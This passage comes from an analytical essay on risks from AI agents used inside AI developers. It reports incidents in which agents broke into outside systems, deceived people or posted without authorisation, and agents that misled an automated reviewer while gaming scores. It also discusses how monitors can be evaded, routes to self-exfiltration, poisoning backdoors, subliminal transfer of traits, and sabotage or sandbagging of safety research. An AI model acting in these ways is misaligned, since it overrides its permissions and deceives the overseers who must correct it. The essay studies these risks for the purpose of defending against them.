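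All of this damage is tiny by the Californian standard. The most likely way for an incident like these to cause serious harm is through shared software, since one bad change to a popular program can reach everyone who installs it. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 published a package under a name that no package had used before, so few people other than security scanners had reason to install it. The agent in AISI's test chose a project that people already used, but a person refused its request.

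### Whether ordinary work offers the same opening

Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, fewer than one in 20,000, compared with about 8% of AISI's runs. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by breaking the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful roughly 80% of the time. These rates measure different situations, so they don't contradict each other. Agents seldom have a reason to reach outside systems when they can finish their task legitimately, but they often have one when they are stuck, connected and trained to persist.

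The risk from internal use then depends on how often ordinary work puts an agent in the second position. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Much internal work can also be completed, unlike an unsolvable hacking puzzle.

However, agents routinely meet missing files, broken tools and refused requests in everyday work. The Medicare agent had met nothing worse than a refusal, and the OpenAI agent that tried to get past the package store in May was only trying to fill in a spreadsheet. The long-horizon model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew had posted in public without authorisation. These episodes suggest that an instruction to hack makes trespass more likely and more damaging but isn't necessary for it.

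Ordinary work may have stronger safeguards than the tests did. Anthropic calculates that the filters on its released Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the system that checks autonomous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably catch the behaviour. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its situation will repeat the agent's mistakes, and would presumably miss a deliberate lie too.

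Newer models also behave better. In the same simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The figure may therefore overstate what they would do to a real company, although Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated when the company was real.

### What the disclosed cases leave out

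Nobody has a full list of such incidents, and developers have good reasons not to volunteer one. Earlier in the year, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. It also reports that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes the company as agreeing that more openness was needed.

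Companies also find only the incidents they search for. Anthropic's first search missed a break-in that was already six months old. A developer that never searched would have nothing to report and would look safer than Anthropic does. Most of the detail comes from the organisations whose agents caused the incidents. METR is independently investigating the four Claude cases for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to records and staff, according to SecurityWeek. The Indian Express notes that METR's November study of research at Anthropic was a separate project.

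Five of the six rows in the table come from hacking tests, partly because developers and AISI keep and reread the records of such tests. These cases are a poor sample of internal work. They could make unauthorized access look more common than it is, because hacking tests encourage it, or less common, because routine jobs get less scrutiny afterwards.

None of the cases shows an agent with a long-term plan. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination and no attempt to evade oversight. AISI also concluded that its agents acted to solve the challenge and that the deception was a by-product. The agent that left accounts and instructions for later agents came closest to planning beyond its own run, but it was still working on the same puzzle. All these agents were easy to spot once somebody looked, because they scanned thousands of addresses, argued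 with strangers in public and wrote down what they were doing. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence of how a patient saboteur would act.

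## Thousands of copies and large computing budgets

Fewer than one in 20,000 of the test runs that Anthropic first searched led to a break-in. That is a low rate for a single agent, but in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform for research and engineering. Anthropic has only a few leading models, so thousands of those agents must have been copies of the same model.

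Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic's monitor screened more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and blocked more than 21,000 of them. Many of the blocked decisions were probably harmless, since a monitor also stops clumsy mistakes and raises false alarms. But at this scale, even a model that did something badly wrong only once in ten million decisions would give Anthropic about a hundred cases a month.

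### What extra copies add

Running many copies of an AI system lets a developer do more work at once. In the Anthropic project where agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, nine agents worked in parallel and shared their findings on a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. Two people would work perhaps 80 hours in a week, about a tenth of that total. If all nine agents ran at the same time, they finished in under four days.

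Agents doing something unwanted get the same advantage. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face shared files and stolen credentials, so each could start from what the others had found.

Copies also share faults, including those that appear only in some situations, because they have the same weights. A large company can usually assume that one dishonest employee is an exception, but a developer cannot assume this about one misbehaving copy. Mowshowitz thinks staff would eventually catch a model that consciously underperformed, but is less sure they would catch poor work caused by a lack of motivation, which he thinks clearly exists to some degree. If every copy worked a little below its best, staff would have no better copy for comparison.

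Running more copies of an AI system doesn't add independent judgement. If ten copies approve a plan, their agreement is worth much less than agreement among ten people with different training and experience. Copying an agent doesn't add permissions either, so a thousand agents that can only read a database still can't change it. But agents with different permissions can combine them, for example when one has a password and another has a network connection. A developer that checks each agent's access separately could miss what the group can do together.

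People have to supervise all this work, and there are far fewer of them than there are copies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Staff have responded by building tools that make the agents' work easier to see and by monitoring chains of agents. They could hardly supervise the agents without such tools, but they then depend on the tools to show them what they need to see.

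### Agents that influence one another

Anthropic's August risk report describes episodes in which agents stopped rival agents, and others in which agents spread objections to a task until all of them refused it. Neither behavior requires a long-term plan or hostility to people.

An agent that can stop another agent's work has some power over its developer's research, even if it has no say in choosing projects. Stopping a duplicate job wastes a little time, but stopping a safety experiment or a monitoring process could do considerable harm. An agent can cause this kind of damage without competing with anyone, as Mythos Preview did when it inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs.

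The shared refusals are more ambiguous. If the task was harmful, the agents that objected first helped their developer by warning the rest. But agents can spread a bad argument in the same way. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead. In both cases, agents changed their behaviour because of what other agents had written, which a developer might not have predicted from testing each agent alone.

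Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Catching gradual behaviour is harder than judging one action at a time, because each message or command may look reasonable by itself.

### Why repeated attempts might give a model away

Large numbers can also help the developer. In its August report, Anthropic argues that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from many kinds of internal misbehaviour because a model would have to misbehave repeatedly to cause it. The argument covers harm that Anthropic could reverse. It excludes diffuse sandbagging, which the report treats separately, and unknown misalignment present across most situations.

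The argument's first premise is that a model inclined to cause harm would probably try more than once, which is plausible when thousands of copies share that inclination and meet similar opportunities. However, Mowshowitz argues that a model clever enough to understand the consequences of failure might wait until it expected to succeed. He compares this to people who hold back when one failed attempt would reveal what they are really like. More capable models might then make fewer but more dangerous attempts.

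Anthropic next argues that many of the attempts would happen where its monitors could see them. Its monitoring is broad but incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges in its stock market filing that monitoring does not reach every deployment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. The August report also discloses one instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Repeated attempts do not make detection more likely if they all happen in the same unmonitored place.

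The third claim is that Anthropic would detect at least one of the attempts it monitored. Mowshowitz doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the misbehaviour Anthropic already sees and tolerates. This objection seems strong because the monitors flag so much and so few cases reach a person. Even if a monitor flagged a dangerous action, staff might mistake it for another reckless shortcut. The monitors are also AI systems, and Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that systems assigned to assess other models have misbehaved.

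Finally, Anthropic argues that it could probably prevent the harm once it had detected an attempt. Because copies are similar, a developer that catches one can search the records of the others for the same behaviour, withdraw them all and change the training. It can't do anything comparable with human employees. But the developer has to understand what it has found. In June, OpenAI's staff saw that agents in their test were using the package store as a message board, and they let the test continue.

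METR reviewed this part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. A review based only on Anthropic's report can test the company's reasoning, but it can't establish whether the monitors work as described.

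Even if all four claims are true, the argument works only when Anthropic detects the attempt before it causes permanent harm, such as the loss of a model's weights. Detection can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered Opus 4.6's January break-in only in August, while assembling material for METR.

Anthropic wrote in 2025, in its first report of this kind, that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that required long, reliable and undetected work, but less about harm from one-off actions. In the August report, Anthropic addresses irreversible threats separately, focusing on self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment, and concludes that it would probably stop them before they caused a catastrophe. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company can reliably prevent future models from escaping.

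### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real model or monitor.

Suppose that agents make attempts one after another until the monitor catches one. Each attempt has probability *s* of succeeding and probability *d* of being caught, and otherwise nothing happens. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds before the monitor catches one. This requires either that the first attempt succeeds, or that nothing happens and a later attempt succeeds before a catch, which again has chance *p*. So *p* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*p*, which gives *p* = *s*/(*s* + *d*).

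Even a mediocre monitor gives a good deal of protection when the developer can respond after each attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the monitor catches half of them, the agents succeed before being caught about 2% of the time. If the monitor catches only a tenth, they succeed about 9% of the time.

Suppose that 100 agents make independent attempts before anyone can respond, each with a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the monitor catches half of all attempts, it will catch about 50, and the developer will know that something is badly wrong. But the chance of at least one success is still 63%, because catching one agent doesn't stop the others already at work. Only a lower chance of success per attempt would reduce it. At 0.1% per attempt, it falls to about 10%.

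Safeguards that make each attempt harder, such as restricted permissions or a monitor that blocks actions before they take effect, are therefore more useful against irreversible harm than reviewing records afterwards. A hundred agents would be only about 0.3% of the number on Anthropic's platform.

Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, however. Suppose 100 agents all use the same method, which has a 1% chance of working at all. The chance that any of them succeeds is still 1%, but if the method works, it works for all 100. The average number of successes is one, as it would be if each agent had an independent 1% chance. Correlation makes it less likely that any agent succeeds, but many more succeed when one does.

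Correlation can also make a monitor much less useful than its average performance suggests. A monitor might have a 50% chance of recognising the agents' shared method, and catch 99% of attempts if it does and none if it doesn't. On average it would catch about half, as in the first example. But agents that could keep trying would succeed before being caught about half the time, instead of 2% of the time, because nothing would stop them if the monitor didn't recognise their method.

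| Illustrative case, with a 1% chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One attempt at a time, monitor catches 50% | About 2% |
| One attempt at a time, monitor catches 10% | About 9% |
| 100 independent attempts at once | About 63% |
| 100 attempts at once that all succeed or all fail | 1% |
| One attempt at a time without limit, monitor catches 99% or none with equal chance | About 50% |

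In practice, the behavior of copies is partly correlated. Copies have different tasks and instructions, and even one model doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, as Anthropic found when it replayed its research model's decision to back away from a real company.

A developer can also reduce the danger by starting with fewer copies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before widespread internal use and first tried it in limited settings with better controls. This resembles the staged trust that Narayanan and Kapoor expect, applied inside the laboratory. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but says it was short and that such reviews rely mostly or entirely on evidence from earlier versions of the model. A small trial would also miss some of the behaviour that appears only when many agents work together.

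### Computing power as an affordance

An agent that can start jobs on its developer's machines has some control over how many copies run. It could run more agents than anyone requested, train or alter another model, or spend far longer on a problem than its task justified. One extra agent among 30,000 would add about 0.003% to total computing use, so staff might not notice it from that total alone.

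An agent could also do harm by wasting computing power or taking it from other work. Soni reports that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Still, an agent that took the same amount of computing power from safety work as from other research would do proportionally much more damage to the safety work.

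Without a network connection, computing power gives an agent little influence outside the company. A connected agent can act on outside systems while its weights stay on the developer's processors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this, so OpenAI was paying for the computing behind the attack. OpenAI could have ended the attack by shutting down the agents' processes if it had known about them.

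Anthropic treats rogue internal deployment and self-exfiltration as separate pathways, and one of the main differences between them is the need for hardware. A rogue copy inside the company can use processors already set up to run it. The developer could not shut down an escaped copy, but that copy would have to find its own processors. The largest models need several specialised processors working together, so an ordinary laptop or web server would not be enough.

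Anthropic's nine-agent project gives a very rough idea of the expense. It cost about $22.50 per agent-hour, or $540 a day for one agent working continuously. That included the agents' experiments, so just staying active might cost less. But a developer spreads the cost of its processors over many users, while a single escaped copy would have to pay for a whole set. The copy would need a steady source of money, stolen computing power or human help, and each of these could attract attention.

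AISI has tested whether models could carry out these steps. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the weights, setting up the model on new machines and keeping it running. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five models. With ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent machines from cloud providers and copy weights that had only simple protection. They had more difficulty passing identity checks at financial and computing companies, and setting up copies that would keep running.

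AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 60% for the best models, up from about 5% in 2023. AISI still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had not seen models try to replicate spontaneously. A model has to complete every step to escape, so its chance of escaping can be much lower than its success rate on separate tasks. Four independent steps at 60% each would give about 13%. But a model that could retry failed steps would do better, and developers have released considerably stronger models since the report.

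The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. When Mythos 5 tried to open the accounts it needed to publish its package, it met the same kind of obstacle as the models in AISI's tests, though it eventually succeeded. OpenAI's agents avoided that obstacle by taking over a sandbox that someone else was renting. They could launch attacks from the sandbox, but running a large model would have required much more hardware, and they could have kept it running only if whoever was paying for it didn't notice the bill.

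## Models that help to build their successors

A model can affect people outside its developer without escaping. If it helps to build a later model that the developer releases, any flaw it introduced there reaches the public. The developer then supplies the processors and users that an escaped copy would have to find for itself. The earlier model needs some authority over research, but it does not need a network connection or stolen credentials.

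An agent has research authority when people act on its choice of experiments, the training data it prepares, or its interpretation of results without redoing the work. Even when people set the research direction, an agent may decide which examples to keep in a dataset, whether a surprising result is only a bug, or which of two monitoring systems to recommend.

Models already routinely shape their successors. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic used transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones. Some models earlier in this chain had some incentive to leave harmful content out of their written reasoning. Anthropic says this is the main indirect pressure it knows of on how Mythos Preview's reasoning looks. Researchers read that reasoning to find out what the model is doing. An inherited habit of leaving things out would make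 it a less reliable guide, though nobody has shown that Mythos Preview inherited one.

### Where somebody could interrupt the process

A flaw has to get past several checks between the earlier model's work and any harm outside the company.

| Step | What could stop a flaw | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agent writes training code, data or a safety analysis | Code review, data filters, spot checks, repeating the experiment | Anthropic's automatic filters cover much of its training data but not all |
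| The developer trains the successor | Monitoring of training | It can find only behaviour that appears during training |
| Staff audit the successor | Behavioural tests, inspection of the model's internals | A narrow flaw may never show itself, and agents may have written the tests |
| The developer decides whether to release it | Outside review, tests by people who did not build it | The decision may depend on a safety finding that is itself wrong |
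| People use the successor | User reports, withdrawal of the model | Some harm may already have happened |

Anthropic expects a narrow flaw to be much easier to plant than a general change of aims, particularly in a model that will monitor other models. It also usually reviews the training data for monitors less strictly. A damaged monitor would weaken a check on every model it watched, though it would not hurt anyone directly. However, writing the code to produce the sabotaged data could attract attention, and a flaw that depends on a trigger helps the saboteur only if the trigger appears in real use and never in an audit.

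Anthropic has tested a key part of the system that monitors its training. It reliably detected datasets known to cause broad misalignment, and about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of the detected hacks to make them harder to catch. After one rewrite, the system still caught every hack often enough to treat it as a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the system no longer caught about 40% of the hacks that often. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. A model preparing data for its successor would have more reason to disguise the data, but it would not normally see the monitor's reasoning.

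### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher. In subliminal learning, an effect described by Alex Cloud and colleagues, the student picks up a trait of the teacher from data unrelated to that trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect in three small models that anyone can download. The researchers told a teacher that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers, trained a student from the same base model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

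The effect varied with the preference and the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on lists from a teacher that preferred a particular animal generally made the student more likely to name that animal, though it had the opposite effect for elephants, dogs and tigers. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly. A Qwen student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such preference. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral8B, and nobody has established why.

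A simple classifier could barely tell the two kinds of number list apart, which is worrying for a developer checking training data. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. But after the animal training, the student model, Qwen, gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%, so a tester would have noticed that something was wrong without knowing what.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complicated than a harmless preference for an animal could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others. The students had learned a backdoor, which is a behaviour together with the condition that triggers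 it, although neither appeared in their training data.

The researchers also used a teacher that had been steered towards cheating at chess against a computer opponent it could not beat fairly. Its students, again trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers not steered towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

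Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and do not claim that this happens in commercial training. They chose conditions that strengthened the effect. In the main backdoor experiment, for example, they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for each next word or number, which contain more information than the text alone, and kept only the half of the data most typical of the teacher. The student never matched its teacher, and training it on ordinary text took 50 times as much data and produced a weaker backdoor.

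An attempt to transfer a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model failed. Training a successor from a new base model may therefore prevent this kind of transfer, while building several releases on the same base may allow it to continue. Nobody has tested this on the largest models.

Filtering data for suspicious words offers little protection if the words don't carry the trait. Researchers have found other ways to prevent the transfer, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that they require knowing which trait to look for. This is a serious limitation for a developer worried about a trait it has not discovered in the teacher.

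### How much data a deliberate flaw needs

A model could deliberately plant a flaw in its successor more directly, by adding documents to the successor's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They included documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Including 250 such documents produced the flaw in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Including 100 was not enough.

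In the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would protect large models because they learn from so much text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and success depended on the number of poisoned examples even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

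An outside attacker who wants to poison a model can put documents on the public web and hope that a developer collects them. An agent that writes training data for its own developer would not depend on that chance. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that poisoning a successor would need more data than one session can produce, so a single lapse would not be enough. This reasoning still seems sound for a single lapse, but an agent whose regular job is to produce data has many sessions.

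Gibberish is also a simple flaw that is easy to notice. Making a model pursue a hidden aim might take far more examples. Further training on clean data weakened a related flaw. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the flaws they introduced would survive the safety training that commercial models go through before release. The largest model in the study was small by current standards.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

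An earlier model could damage its successor by building poor training exercises, even without touching the data. If an exercise rewards cheating, the model in training may learn to cheat, and the habit may spread to behaviour unrelated to the exercise. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail and a cheating one could pass. A control group trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Some models had first trained on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers hoped that if a model did not see cheating as wrong, learning to cheat would not lead it to other kinds of misconduct, but it still did.

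Anthropic has also deliberately produced misaligned models in this way, using Claude Sonnet 4. It did not find that small changes to its normal training readily led to subtle misalignment or a consistent harmful aim. This is reassuring about accidental misalignment, although Anthropic has limited confidence that the result applies to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable.

Such accidents do happen. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the training exercises for loopholes and fixed many problems, but it missed some and trained the model on the flawed exercises. As agents write more of these exercises, the quality of a successor's training will depend more on how careful those agents are.

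### Agents that do safety research

Developers rely on safety research to judge their next model, so dishonest work would do the most damage there. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage this research. They placed Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The tasks included producing training data and choosing monitors, often for the model's own replacement. Software flagged some transcripts as possible sabotage, but every one that a person checked was a false alarm.

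The early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, especially with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is much better than secret sabotage, because the researcher knows the work has not been done. Refusals could still slow some kinds of safety research more than others. Anthropic later traced a rise in refusals of safety research to an imbalance in its training data and corrected it.

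A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which is a weakness of this test. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the early Opus 4.5 did so about half as often. Souly and Kirk's team also acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of not being caught. The models tested are also now several generations old.

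*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) examines whether people would notice sabotage. A team playing the saboteur could interfere at any stage of a new project, from the design of the experiment to the presentation of the results, and auditors struggled to catch it. According to the paper, current models do not appear to sabotage research unprompted, so these results are evidence about how well auditors detect sabotage, not how often it happens. But they make the good behaviour in AISI's test more important, since a developer could not rely on auditors to catch a model that behaved badly.

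Developers have to weigh this risk against the benefits of delegating safety research, which may be large. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small models, including deception, reward hacking and deferring to a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and receive a score.

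For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any one benchmark at its baseline scored zero overall. This made it harder to do well by exploiting a single weak test.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with experience in safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 tries. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers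 $150.

They then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, with roughly 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 brought its score to 65% on an automated audit of the same ten faults. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. If this kind of work succeeds more generally, a developer could make a new model safer quickly and cheaply, but another model would then have done much of the work of shaping its character.

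A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt. To guard against cheating, they had kept the final test data out of the agents' reach, used a separate program for scoring, and refused to score code that the reviewer had not approved. However, the reviewer was also Opus 4.8, and the researchers note that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

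These precautions also relied on the faults being measurable. With a hidden test and an independent scorer, a developer can use an agent's work without trusting the agent. Much safety research has no such test, so the developer depends much more on the agent's honesty. For example, someone may have to judge whether an experiment's results apply to a model more capable than any that exists.

### Sabotage, sandbagging and mistakes

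A model can produce misleading research by deliberately making the result wrong, by deliberately working below its ability, or by making a mistake. The people who later use a flawed successor may suffer equally in all three cases, but preventing each requires different checks.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning for bad intentions may catch sabotage, but it won't catch a mistake made without any. Repeating an experiment can expose both tampering and error. It is less useful against sandbagging, because nobody can repeat an experiment that the agent never suggested. A developer can instead compare how much its models improve on safety tasks and on other tasks. Anthropic has seen similar improvement on both from one model to the next, which is mild evidence against sandbagging. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* cites OpenAI as reporting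 signs of covert underperformance in some models.

Mistakes alone could cause serious trouble. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents' research could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving the developer confident in a successor that is not safe. The paper sets aside sabotage and cases in which researchers know they have failed to make a successor safe. The danger is greatest in work that calls for judgement and is hard to check. Since copies of one model share its faults, their errors may not cancel out.

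Mistakes are probably the most common of the three cases today, but they matter less to the dispute about misalignment. Subliminal learning does not fit any of the three, because a misaligned teacher model could pass on its misalignment while doing its assigned work as well as it could, with no harmful act for a monitor to catch.

### Whether the harm has to wait for release

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these experiments and still hold that harm comes with deployment, when a flawed model first gets users and permissions. The developer can test the model before release, or offer it to a few customers first. If something goes wrong later, a developer that has not published the weights can withdraw the model, whereas it could not shut down a copy that had self-exfiltrated.

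This objection is right about where the successor gets its power, but it does not show that safeguards can wait until then. The cause may lie months earlier, in a dataset or an experiment that nobody looks at again. Carmakers inspect brakes at the factory even though a faulty brake hurts nobody until someone drives the car. Anthropic's pathways usually describe an early step toward a catastrophe, which Bowman (2025) called "the key first action" in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the company's first sabotage report. Anthropic concentrates on these steps because it expects the great majority of the risk to involve at least one of them or something similar.

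Tests at release examine the finished model's behaviour, so they may miss a flaw that needs an unusual trigger. Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate poisoning to be especially difficult to find in an audit. Release tests are weaker still if an earlier model helped to write them or supplied the research that staff used to decide what to test for.

A developer may also never release the successor and instead use it to help build the next model, as Anthropic might with Model 2. A flaw could then pass through several private models before reaching one that outsiders could examine. A long chain makes the original cause harder to trace, but it does not necessarily make harm more likely, because each new round of training and auditing would give the developer another chance to catch the flaw or remove it by accident.

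No developer has disclosed a case in which a model deliberately corrupted its successor. The experiments show that some of the necessary steps are possible, but mostly in small models and with flaws that researchers planted. A model attempting sabotage would have to combine those steps without practice and get past checks that may improve before the successor is finished. A model can also pass on its tendencies unintentionally, which requires much less. Anthropic says this often happens when a successor is trained on its predecessor's outputs. A developer can reduce both risks during research by recording which model produced each dataset and, as Chen and colleagues did, by keeping some tests inaccessible to the agents doing the research.

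## Employees and executives as a route to the outside world

A flawed successor model reaches the public only if people at the developer decide to release it. Those people can also do many things a confined agent can't, such as sign a contract or telephone a minister. A model with no internet connection still exchanges text with them all day. It could persuade an employee to do something the company forbids, or shape decisions through the analysis and advice that staff request. The company's leaders could also use a private model to gain power for themselves. In that case, the model might cause harm without being misaligned, by doing what its users asked.

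### AI against champion debaters

The most direct evidence on persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

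The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies that all the human persuaders would argue for. They averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them tried again after about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

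| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while its other leads use pooled results. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, its lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after. The debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

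Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted the change in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims.

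In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An AI trying to change somebody's politics would therefore have to keep persuading them, but an agent that needed an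 engineer to approve one request would only have to be convincing until the engineer approved it.

### Acting against one's own interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They made the same prediction about forecasting world events, particularly against teams of people with simple automated tools. The experiments show that AI can outperform trained humans at some kinds of persuasion, but they do not test the prediction about self-interest, because somebody who changes their mind about a government policy is not acting against their own interest. The debaters also argued alone, and they could not use prepared text because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting.

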